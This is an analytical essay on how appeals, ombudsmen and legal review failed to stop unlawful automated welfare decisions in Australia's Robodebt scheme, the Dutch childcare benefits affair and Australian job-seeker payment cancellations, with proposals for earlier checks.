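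The department could keep using averaging despite these rulings because recipients who won had nothing left to challenge, so only the department could appeal to the second tier and from there to the Federal Court. If it had appealed and lost, the ruling would have been public, and a court's ruling would have bound it in every similar case. Instead, it accepted each defeat, giving up only the debt in question, and continued to use the method. It also failed to tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings when new cases came up, which the Royal Commission considered a breach of the government's duty to litigate fairly. Some members went on accepting averaging, and the department cited the disagreement among members as a reason to continue.

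Some of this was probably neglect. The official who managed the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read Carney's ruling and that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department also claimed to be sparing recipients the stress of further litigation. But neither explanation fits a May 2018 recommendation against appealing another case, on the grounds that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole program.

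Carney told the commission that Human Services usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, ABC News (2023) reported. He called its failure to appeal these rulings the main reason the program lasted so long. He is not a neutral witness, since the department had ignored his own decisions, but the commission also found that keeping the rulings out of public view had helped the program continue. Carney thought publicity would have ended it sooner than the three or four years it took, though not immediately.

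Few recipients reached the tribunal. By the end of February 2017, only 106 people had applied to it about the online system that financial year, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database. Carney estimated that people challenged 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) of the unlawful debts there across the whole program. He compared the number of debts challenged at the tribunal, which the Royal Commission had established, with the total number of unlawful debts (University of Sydney, 2023).

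The estimate looks about right, though it may be slightly low. Of 794,000 debts, 0.05% is about 400, which suggests that Carney's count was close to the 431 decisions that questioned averaging. Adding the 114 that accepted it gives about 1 debt in 1,450. The count may also miss cases decided on other grounds, such as payslips the recipient had managed to find. But even if the true share were four times Carney's figure, 499 of every 500 debts would never have reached the tribunal.

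### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

By the end of 2016 the program had become a public controversy, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was receiving many complaints. In January 2017 the Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative. The investigation's scope included whether the program followed the law.

The report, released in April, found that Human Services should have planned better and managed the risks from the outset, and that it had explained the system poorly to recipients and staff. It recommended improvements but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission thought the report had dealt inadequately with whether the debts were accurate.

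One reason was that officials at Social Services misled the investigators. At a meeting on 16 January, the officials present knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Social Services then asked one of the lawyers who wrote that advice for another opinion. Under pressure, she advised that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that she probably knew it was. When the Ombudsman's office asked about the program's legal basis, Social Services at first held back the 2014 advice. On 1 March it sent both opinions and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the program to meet the earlier concerns. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it classed as serious corrupt conduct.

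Deception only partly explains the result. By early March, the investigators held two contradictory legal opinions and a 2015 ministerial brief that mentioned a need for legislation. The Ombudsman's office could have compelled officials to explain the contradictions, taken its own legal advice or tried to refer the question to the tribunal. Instead, it relied heavily on a letter in which the head of Social Services vouched for the program's legality. It seems not to have known about the tribunal's rulings. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* describes how the office's staff drafted a passage on legality that the acting Ombudsman left out.

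The Royal Commission concluded that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", because ministers and officials could cite it against their critics. A minister who took over the program at the end of 2017 received a briefing that credited the Ombudsman with conclusions that were not in the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission repeated the misreading in its 2026 report, which states that the Ombudsman found the program consistent with legislation.

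Much the same thing happened two years later. The Ombudsman's draft follow-up report had a section on legality. In March 2019 the new head of Human Services objected to it, writing that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section. Two weeks later, Human Services received draft advice from the government's solicitors that a recipient challenging averaging in court had good prospects of winning.

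### How two lawsuits ended averaging

That recipient was Madeleine Masterton, who had applied to the Federal Court for judicial review in February 2019. Five days after she filed, Human Services recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission found that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging, much as it had at the tribunal. But a second recipient, Deanna Amato, filed a similar case in June.

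The lawsuits forced the government to get a serious answer on whether averaging was lawful. An outside law firm had already given Social Services an unwelcome opinion in August 2018, and the department had paid the bill and left the opinion in draft. Leaving advice in draft was harder with a court date approaching. In March 2019 the government's solicitors recommended seeking an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, who is the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. Human Services took five months to send the request. In an opinion received on 24 September, the Solicitor-General concluded that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

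On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared in Amato's case that averaged tax data could not establish that she owed a debt. The government had already given up the method because two people had sued and it expected to lose, so the court ended Robodebt only indirectly. No judge heard a contested argument about averaging.

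### The scale and the compensation

According to Carney, the program raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or cancel $1.751 billion. In the class action that began on the day of the minister's announcement, the Federal Court put the debts at a minimum of $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and found that the government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had budgeted for savings of almost $4.8 billion, but the Royal Commission found that the program saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run, suspend and unwind.

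The government admitted in the class action that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about $112 million, on top of the refunds. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about what officials had known, many of them new to the claimants. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official acted unlawfully and either knew it or did not care.

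Two members of the class sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a new one. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, with up to $73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After the litigation funder takes its $35 million, they would receive an average of about $3,500 each.

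Under the settlement, someone from whom the government collected money on an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Someone who paid nothing can get $1,000 but has to show that the debt caused harm. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if a debt contributed to that death. It pays nothing to people whose debts were based on income details they supplied themselves in reply to a letter.

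Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* dates the fixed payments from October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments from mid-2028. A person who received a debt notice in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years. Unlike merits review, the settlement makes the government pay more than it wrongly took, but it came too late to affect anyone's choices in 2015.

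### Did appeals fail, or had legal advice failed first?

The Royal Commission's report supports two readings of Robodebt. In its chapter on automation, the commission called the program a massive systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression". If that is right, governments should put their effort into controls before launch.

The tribunal's record only partly supports this. Its members mostly got the law right, and one of them had set out the central flaw in full by March 2017, about 32 months before averaging ended. The problem was that the tribunal did not publish these rulings, the department did not have to apply them to anyone else, and only the department could take them further. A government can change all of these rules while still relying on appeals, and Australia has since changed some of them, including by requiring the new tribunal to publish its significant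 decisions. Kyrou believes that under the new rules the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. But the program had already run for 20 months by then, so better appeals would have shortened the harm without preventing it.

On the other reading, the early controls failed first. Before anybody received a letter, lawyers had identified the problem and a test had confirmed it. Acting on either would have cost far less than any later remedy. The Royal Commission thought that if Social Services had been required to attach its legal advice to the Cabinet proposal, other departments might have asked what had changed since the advice was given. Nothing had changed. The Commission recommended making it a rule to attach such advice.

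That reading better explains how the program began, but it does not show that a formal legal sign-off would have stopped it. When Social Services needed a lawyer to approve averaging in 2017, it got an opinion approving it within weeks. The commission doubted that an opinion of that quality would have survived scrutiny by the government's central legal office, so it matters a great deal whether the lawyer works for the department that wants the approval.

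What the reviewer can see also matters. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and an impact assessment by the same officials would probably have omitted it too. An independent reviewer who relied on their description could have approved the program in good faith. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the business rules behind automated decisions, and that the government consider a body with the power to audit them. An auditor with access to the software could have entered the student's two fortnights of work and seen that it calculated a debt for the other 24.

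## Dutch childcare benefits: appeal courts that upheld the error

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority made parents repay whole years of childcare benefit, often because of small gaps in their paperwork, and wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2011 until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court agreed with the tax authority. During Robodebt in Australia, by contrast, tribunal members ruled against the benefits agency, but it carried on regardless.

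Software helped choose which families officials checked, but the demand for full repayment came from an interpretation of a statute.

### How a small gap cost a whole year

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays an advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. In 2019 the average recipient had €6,500 of eligible costs, received €4,700 and paid the other €1,800. These figures come from *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State) studied its own rulings. The Council advises the government on bills, and a separate division serves as the highest general administrative court.

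The Childcare Act required parents to account for the money and to pay their own share. It did not specify what should happen if they could prove only some of the payments. The tax authority considered such parents entitled to nothing for that year.

One family received €15,937 for 2014 and could account for all but €2,174 of it. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the family owed the full amount. If the tax authority had counted the costs the family could prove, they would have kept €13,763. For 2015, the family again received €15,937 but could not account for €8,016. Over the two years, they owed €31,874 under the all-or-nothing reading. They would have owed about €10,190, still a large debt, under a proportionate approach.

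Repayment demands often covered several years. The tax authority did not begin to check advances systematically until 2009, so parents could suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros for childcare they had used years earlier.

### What the software did

The tax authority also used a model to decide which recipients to examine more closely. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, a commentary by campaigners, the model calculated the probability that a recipient was committing fraud. Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) describes it as a self-learning algorithm, which makes it a form of machine learning.

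The two accounts differ on the role of nationality. Bouwmeester writes that the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, while OpenGlobalRights writes that the model disproportionately flagged parents who were not Dutch.

The model influenced which families had to produce receipts, but the reading of the statute determined how much benefit they lost if one was missing. Suppose 100 families in each of two groups of 1,000 have a small gap in their records. If the model sends 40% of one group and 10% of the other for checking, 40 families in the first group and 10 in the second lose a year's benefit. A fairer model that sent 25% of each group for checking would change this to 25 families in each, for the same total of 50. Each would still lose the full year's benefit, because only a different reading of the law could reduce the penalty.

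The tax authority could also suspect families without using a model. In the best-known group of cases, a fraud team within the authority acted on tips about a single childminding agency.

Bouwmeester gives an early estimate of 26,000 people wrongly labelled as fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. The government has since proposed extending compensation to further groups. The advisory arm of the Council of State (Raad van State) accepted that the extension mostly served the scheme's purpose, but warned that it would make the scheme more uneven and might cause more delay.

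### Eight years of upheld decisions

A parent who disputed a demand had to file an objection with the tax authority, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Council of State. The Council ruled on 1,591 childcare benefit appeals between 2008 and 2020, and about 1,000 of them concerned decisions that cut the benefit to zero.

In the first of these cases, the strict reading looked reasonable. The parents could prove nothing or almost nothing, and in one case could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Some had given their login details to crooked agencies that claimed in their names. The judges accepted that such parents should repay everything, partly because the legislature had deliberately left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials soften the rules when they were unfair.

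From late 2012 the court extended this reading to parents who could prove most of their payments. The tax authority argued that if it could reclaim only the missing contribution, parents would have no financial reason to pay it. This argument has some merit, since few parents were checked and those who were caught would only have paid what they already owed. But the tax authority could already fine people for fraud, by up to 100% of the amount, according to Bouwmeester. Taking back a whole year's benefit punished people who had lost a receipt as heavily as people who had never meant to pay.

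Some judges saw the problem at the time. The district court in Rotterdam began taking a proportionate approach in 2013 and wrote to the Council of State about it. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Council never answered it or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings. Bouwmeester describes the Council as consistently overruling lower courts that took a milder view, although the court's president has said few lower courts pushed back.

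The Council did relax the rules in limited ways. In 2016 it limited recovery to five years and stopped the tax authority from reclaiming benefit over rounding differences. In April 2019 it ruled for parents who had lost a full year's benefit over a payment gap of €115, in a case reported by the tax publisher Nextens.

Judges also encouraged settlements, which ended about 100 cases from 2015 onwards. These helped the families involved, but the court concluded that they had probably kept it from fixing the underlying problem. Nobody recorded the settlements or told the district courts about them, so, as with the unpublished Robodebt rulings, successful cases did not help other claimants.

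On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), who annotated one of the rulings for a law journal, summarise it as requiring the tax authority to weigh the interests at stake. The judges interpreted the same statutory provisions differently, and most legal scholars who have since written about the earlier interpretation think it was wrong.

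### Why the court took so long

In its study, the Council apologises to parents and concludes that it could and should have changed course earlier. According to the study, the judges had held that the Act required full repayment, and they believed this ruling left them no room to ask whether full repayment was proportionate. They debated the question intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some of those involved said that colleagues valued consistency so highly that it was hard to raise doubts about the result in a particular case.

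The judges had also settled on their interpretation before they had seen many cases. The Council decided only 22 childcare benefit appeals from 2008 to 2010. According to Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), a companion study by a group of the court's judges and lawyers, the appeals were spread across 61 judges over the years, an average of about 26 rulings each. A panel heard only about one case in eight, and a judge sitting alone usually set aside 30 minutes for a hearing.

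The administrative judges also rarely saw what happened after they ruled, because disputes over debt collection went to the civil courts. When they asked how a family would cope, the tax authority's representatives told them that parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months, after which the authority would not pursue the rest unless the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In practice, officials ignored some of a family's other debts when they worked out what it could afford.

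This explanation is believable but incomplete. The court investigated itself, and the outside committee that oversaw the work said the interviews had not shown it clearly what role the court's culture played. The court also points out that a proportionate reading would not have helped parents who could prove nothing.

In these appeals, parents did not complain to the Council about profiling by nationality, and the Council saw no sign of it. That is unsurprising, since an appeal examined whether a family could account for its benefit. A parent could lose, or even win, without learning why the tax authority had picked their file. Australian tribunal members, by contrast, could see the faulty calculation.

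### The Ombudsman and the 232 families

The National Ombudsman became involved after a lawyer complained in February 2016 about slow replies to seven objections. The resulting investigation covered 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The Ombudsman's report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), reconstructs what happened.

The fraud team had received tips, and inspectors visited 20 childminders and then the agency. They found problems with the records but reached no final conclusion about any family's entitlement. In July 2014 the tax authority nevertheless told the parents that their benefit would stop on 1 September, and only afterwards asked them for evidence.

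Many parents could not pay for childcare from September without the benefit. The tax authority then held that they had not paid the full year's costs, and also reclaimed the benefit they had received from January to August. It had caused the missed payments that it used against them. The parents filed 390 objections, although the decisions did not specify which documents were missing. The tax authority missed the legal deadline on 41% of the objections, by an average of 18 months.

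The Ombudsman recommended that the tax authority follow the lawful procedure before stopping a benefit, say exactly which documents were missing, apologise to the parents and compensate them, and recheck earlier decisions against a March 2017 Council of State ruling in the parents' favour.

In its reply, the tax authority accepted most of this (Belastingdienst, 2017). In July 2016 it had stopped cutting off benefits during investigations, and it was already rechecking the cases. It offered apologies case by case but no general compensation, and told parents who had suffered losses to file a claim. It also reported that about half of the group still had no right to the benefit after reassessment. That figure is weak evidence of fraud, because the tax authority was still using the all-or-nothing reading in 2017.

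A letter from Belastingdienst (2018) shows that the Ombudsman was still asking about apologies in April 2018. Nextens reported that the Ombudsman later asked the responsible minister again to find a solution for the families.

The investigation exposed unfair treatment two years before the court changed its position, while individual appeals had been slow to correct it. But it covered only one group of families, and the investigators assumed that parents normally had to prove they had paid in full. The Council of State had already sided with parents from this group, so it probably did not see the report as a criticism of its own rulings.

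### Parliament's share of the blame

Bouwmeester examines the affair as a failure of parliamentary and judicial control and finds weaknesses before and after the law took effect. When parliament passed the benefits legislation, it paid little attention to what repayment demands might do to families. The government acknowledged that advances based on estimates would produce errors, but expected recipients to bear that risk.

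Political pressure made matters worse after news broke in 2013 that a Bulgarian criminal group had been claiming Dutch benefits. Parliament debated the case and within six months unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law. The Council of State's advisers had warned that the bill would weaken people's legal protection and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. The junior finance minister had also warned that innocent people might suffer, but most members wanted even stricter rules.

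A few members of parliament pursued the parents' complaints, but the government withheld documents from them as "personal opinions on policy" and for a long time gave parliament incomplete information about the use of nationality. A later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reached a similar conclusion about all three branches of the state, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

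Bouwmeester does not claim to have fully explained why these controls failed. In later work, which Carney summarises, he adds that complicated rules and a lack of legal aid weaken after-the-fact review. Both make a court less likely to hear a well-argued case before its interpretation becomes hard to change.

### Could an earlier check have caught either fault?

An impact assessment could probably have caught the problem with the scoring model if it had required the tax authority to list each input and give a reason for it. The authority might have defended holding nationality data, because people without lawful residence cannot get the benefit. It would have found it much harder to explain why nationality should count towards a prediction of fraud.

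Removing nationality from the model's inputs would not have been enough, since other inputs can act as proxies for it. It would have been better to check a random sample of applications before launch, alongside those the model selected. If Dutch and non-Dutch families made mistakes at similar rates but the model picked one group far more often, the check would have revealed the bias. Someone outside the tax authority would have needed to see the inputs and results, given how little the authority told parliament. Amsterdam later tested a welfare fraud model for bias and dropped the model.

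The harsh reading of the law would have been harder to catch. Before 2011, a lawyer comparing the tax authority's practice with the Act might have noticed that the Act did not require full repayment. After the Council's first rulings, the lawyer would have had to approve the practice. Testing the rules on sample families would have shown that a parent could lose €15,937 over a few hundred euros, but testers who checked only whether the system followed the law would have recorded a pass. They would have needed instructions to report disproportionate results, and someone willing to act on the report.

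When the government drafted the general law on income-related benefits in 2004, the Council of State's advisers warned that a system making decisions on this scale needed a hardship clause. The government ignored the advice, and parliament voted down amendments that would have added one. The judges later cited the missing clause as a reason for reading the law strictly, so including it would have given parents a much stronger argument from the first appeal onwards. Parliament added a hardship clause and an explicit duty of proportionality only after the court changed course in 2019.

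## Australian job-seeker payments: a system that did not follow a change in the law

After the childcare affair, the Dutch parliament gave officials more discretion to soften a harsh rule. Australia's parliament did something similar for unemployed people in 2022, when it let officials decide whether to cancel a benefit in cases where cancellation had been mandatory. Nobody changed the software, so it kept cancelling payments automatically and unlawfully for another 27 months.

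A separate fault in how the benefits system assigned wages to fortnights lasted from at least 2003 until 2020 and may have affected 3 million people. Both systems applied fixed rules.

### Demerits and penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia decides on the most serious penalties. Contracted employment agencies, known as providers, supervise most job seekers.

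The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how penalties build up. A provider records a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are realistic, and after the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone it considers capable of the tasks enters the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse, two weeks' for the second and four weeks' for the third. After the third, they also have to apply for the benefit again.

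An officer at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for that third failure and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This was lawful when the system was built, because the Act said the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty, which left nothing to decide once the officer had rejected the excuse.

### From "must" to "may"

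On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. If the job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the old law required the penalty, while the new law allowed an officer not to impose it.

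The software had no step for this decision, and officers didn't make it either. The same inputs led to cancellation on both 7 and 8 April, but the 8 April cancellation was unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion.

A design review in 2018 would have been right to pass this part of the system. Rerunning the original tests in 2022 would not have revealed the problem, because the expected answers were based on the old law. Linking each rule in the software to the section of the Act behind it, as the Ombudsman now advises, would have been more useful, because someone could then have searched for the amended section and found the cancellation rule.

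### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR had wanted the amendment partly because a more flexible law would make an existing lenient practice easier to justify. If an officer accepted someone's excuse shortly after a cancellation, Services Australia restored the payment at once. DEWR therefore thought the amendment brought the law into line with what officials already did, and it told the Ombudsman that it had not expected its processes to change.

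The explanatory memorandum partly supports DEWR's account, since it too reflected an intention to leave processes unchanged. But it said that officials could decide against a penalty that was "otherwise not the appropriate response", and the amended section set no limits on that choice. The Ombudsman's conclusion that the cancellations were contrary to law is the better view, because DEWR's intentions could not remove a decision that parliament had written into the Act.

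Services Australia nearly caught the problem a year before the amendment took effect. In April 2021, its staff asked DEWR for more detail on the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view.

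A similar misunderstanding arose inside DEWR. The policy team and the lawyers together knew enough to see the problem, but the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Routine checks did not find the problem. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested those rules against the Act. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed automatic cancellation was lawful.

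DEWR later hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the whole computer system. In June 2025 Deloitte concluded that the system's logic did not match the policy or the law, and that Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced. Deloitte had to correct some footnotes and references in its report, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. But the Ombudsman had found the cancellation error in a separate investigation, so that finding does not depend on Deloitte's work.

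### The delay and the compensation

External lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing the pause, and first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the affair, reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. If these were spread evenly over the period, about 350 would have come after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the people using the provider-run service.

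The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR knew enough to stop well before July 2024, but did not decide whether it should have stopped in September 2023. There is a good case that it should have, because four weeks without payment cost a job seeker at least $1,430 at 2025 rates, and many were already living below the poverty line. An unnecessary pause would have cost the government the same amount per person, which it could easily afford.

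The Guardian reported a much higher figure in September 2025, saying that more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally. However, the Ombudsman cites that article in connection with a different power, which allows cancellation when someone whose payment is suspended does not get back in touch within four weeks. In September 2024 DEWR found that its software had started the four weeks too early, giving people two days less than they were entitled to.

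DEWR argues that many of these people lost nothing, because in its data a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. That may well be true of most of them, but it does not show that the cancellations were lawful or that people had money in the meantime.

To compensate the 964 people, DEWR tried to work out what an officer would have decided about each of them in 2022, which no formula can establish. Robodebt's refunds mostly avoided this problem because officials could recalculate the debts. DEWR offered compensation only to those who it thought would have kept their payments. By December 2025 it had paid 604 people about $873,000 in total, an average of $1,445. It invited the others to send more information, and anyone claiming further losses had to apply separately.

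The Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it left people to find old evidence after a mistake by the agencies and a delay of up to three years. DEWR replied that the compensation scheme required it to consider each person's actual loss. But paying $1,445 for each of the 985 cancellations would have cost about $1.4 million, which is under $500,000 more than DEWR had already recommended. Given the small extra cost to the government, a flat payment would have been simpler and fairer, with individual claims kept for larger losses.

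On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling payments for failing to reconnect and suspending them for refusing work. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions, and said that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under these rules in the year before the pause. The penalties covered by the Ombudsman's investigation are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, said that these penalties would resume only with safeguards that include human involvement, probably in early 2027.

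Human involvement will help only if it comes at the right step. The old process already had a human officer, but that officer decided on the excuse, not the penalty. Officers will also need better information, since the Ombudsman found that providers often recorded only minimal, generic background about job seekers.

### Wages that fell across two fortnights

The other error, known as income apportionment, affected people who worked while receiving benefits. Until December 2020, wages counted by law in the benefit fortnight in which a person first earned, derived or received them. But an employer's pay period often overlaps two benefit fortnights. The system spread the wages evenly over the pay period and divided them between the two fortnights, regardless of when the person had worked.

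Suppose a new benefit fortnight begins ten days into a casual worker's pay fortnight, and she earns $700, all of it in the last four days of the pay fortnight. By law, the whole $700 belongs in the second benefit fortnight. Apportionment treats her as earning $50 a day, so it puts $500 in the first benefit fortnight and $200 in the second. If her full benefit is $400 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 (invented figures), the law reduces her benefit by $300 over the two fortnights, but apportionment reduces it by only $250, so she is overpaid by $50.

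If she earns $1,400 in those four days, the mistake leaves her underpaid instead. Under the law, she loses her entire $400 benefit for the second fortnight and keeps her full benefit for the first. Apportionment puts $1,000 of her earnings in the first fortnight and $400 in the second, so she loses $400 and then $150, which is $150 more than she should lose in total.

Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) dates the practice from at least 2003 to 2020. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) reports that the method affected the debts of up to 3 million people. Each of them had at least one debt, so the number of debts could be higher. The number of errors could therefore be far above Carney's minimum of 100,000.

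The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* describes the method as a genuine misreading of the law that had saved people paperwork. A genuine misreading is plausible, since the errors did not always favour the government. The document also puts the median affected debt at $330 and the average age of the debts at 19 years, which helps explain why so few people would have thought an appeal worthwhile.

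### Chaplin's case

Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance, a benefit for young people, while working casual shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015. His payslips listed his total weekly hours but not the days he worked. He also reported his pay after tax, when the rules required the amount before tax. In October 2019 the government told him he owed $911.98.

An internal reviewer upheld the debt, but the old Administrative Appeals Tribunal set that decision aside. The Department of Social Services applied for a second review, in which the tribunal put the debt at $806.16. Chaplin appealed to the Full Court of the Federal Court, which dismissed his case in July 2025. He then appealed to the High Court.

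By then, the government had accepted that apportionment was unlawful. The remaining question was how to treat wages when nobody could establish which fortnight the person had earned them in. Chaplin argued that such wages could not count at all. Before the ruling, Rudge and O'Donovan (2026) described the case in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* as a test of how satisfied the government must be before it recovers a debt, which had also been a central issue in Robodebt.

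All five judges rejected Chaplin's argument on 17 June 2026. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) requires officials to count such wages in the fortnight when the person received them. This rule is workable because a payslip or bank record usually shows the date of payment. Chaplin's approach would have protected people who had lost their records, but it would have ignored wages that everyone agreed a person had received.

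The Department of Social Services announced that anyone with an affected debt from before 5 December 2025 can now apply for a one-off payment of up to $600 for each eligible debt. For many people, the payment would be more than the original debt.

### Would the new tribunal have caught either error?

Both errors had ended before the Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, so the reforms that followed the Royal Commission came too late to stop them. The reforms would probably have helped more with apportionment than with the cancellations.

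Chaplin's case eventually went through the old tribunal to the courts and produced a binding answer on apportionment. The department also behaved better than Human Services had during Robodebt, because when it lost the first review, it sought a second one instead of giving up a single debt and carrying on quietly. But the answer came more than five years after the method had ended. Carney found that people challenged one in 2,000 Robodebt debts. At that rate, roughly 1,500 of the 3 million apportioned debts would have gone to the tribunal, so a lack of cases is unlikely to fully explain the delay.

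In the apportionment case, a member of the new tribunal who noticed the flaw in one calculation could have prompted its President to notify ministers. The revived Administrative Review Council could have examined the problem across government. Once the tribunal published the ruling, advocates could also have used it in other cases.

The case also shows a difficulty with forcing departments to follow every tribunal ruling. In 2024, the head of Social Services declined to apply a tribunal ruling more widely. The refusal resembled Robodebt, but the department turned out to be right about the law. A better rule would require a department that disagrees with a ruling to appeal promptly and say so publicly.

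In the Ombudsman's account, the tribunal played no part in bringing the unlawful cancellations to light. At a rate of one challenge in 2,000, the 985 cancellations would most likely have led to none. The penalty also lasted only four weeks, while Services Australia aims to finish an internal review within 49 days. Even a successful appeal might not have exposed the fault, because a tribunal member could have used the discretion to restore the payment without realising that the software had omitted that discretion.

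Better explanations might have made the error easier to spot. An officer who had to explain in writing why cancellation was appropriate would have seen that nobody had considered whether it was. The Ombudsman found that Services Australia's penalty letters did not explain its decisions well enough. In August 2025 the Council published a guide to writing statements of reasons.

### Australia's rules in December 2026

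The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary to make a safeguard that might have helped, the Digital Protections Framework. This legal instrument was to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility in employment services. Parliament set no deadline, and although DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, it postponed the framework after the Royal Commission reported so that it would match a planned national framework for automated decisions.

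The Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason to have nothing in place for three years, because the secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later. DEWR said many of the protections already existed in practice, but its practices had missed the cancellation error. DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and aims to bring it into force in 2027, five years after parliament required the instrument.

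The national framework is also still a plan, although the Royal Commission recommended one in 2023. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and in July 2026 it made the framework one of five AI safety priorities, iTnews reported. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill that September. An article on her website (Chaney, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Attorney-General as saying that consultations were continuing, and says the government is unlikely to support her bill.

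Chaney's bill would require risk assessments and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). A ban would not have been enough in 2022, because automatic cancellation was already unlawful and nobody had noticed. To catch the problem, agencies would have had to repeat the risk assessment whenever the law changed, much as Denmark expects authorities to monitor systems after launch.

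Another bill would move in the opposite direction. As the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warned in June, the bill would allow software to decide a disabled person's support needs and access to funding under the National Disability Insurance Scheme. It requires the government to issue guidance on automation but does not specify what that guidance must contain. DEWR's experience suggests that parliament should at least require the guidance to be in force before any automation begins.

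A narrower duty under the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. It covers federal agencies and many private organisations that use personal information in software to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. It applies only if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the duty applies to decisions made from that date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

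Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of personal information the software uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone and the kinds it helps to make. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, cites the regulator's guidance that a decision is not exempt just because a person reviews the software's output. This matters for a system like DEWR's, in which a human officer took part.

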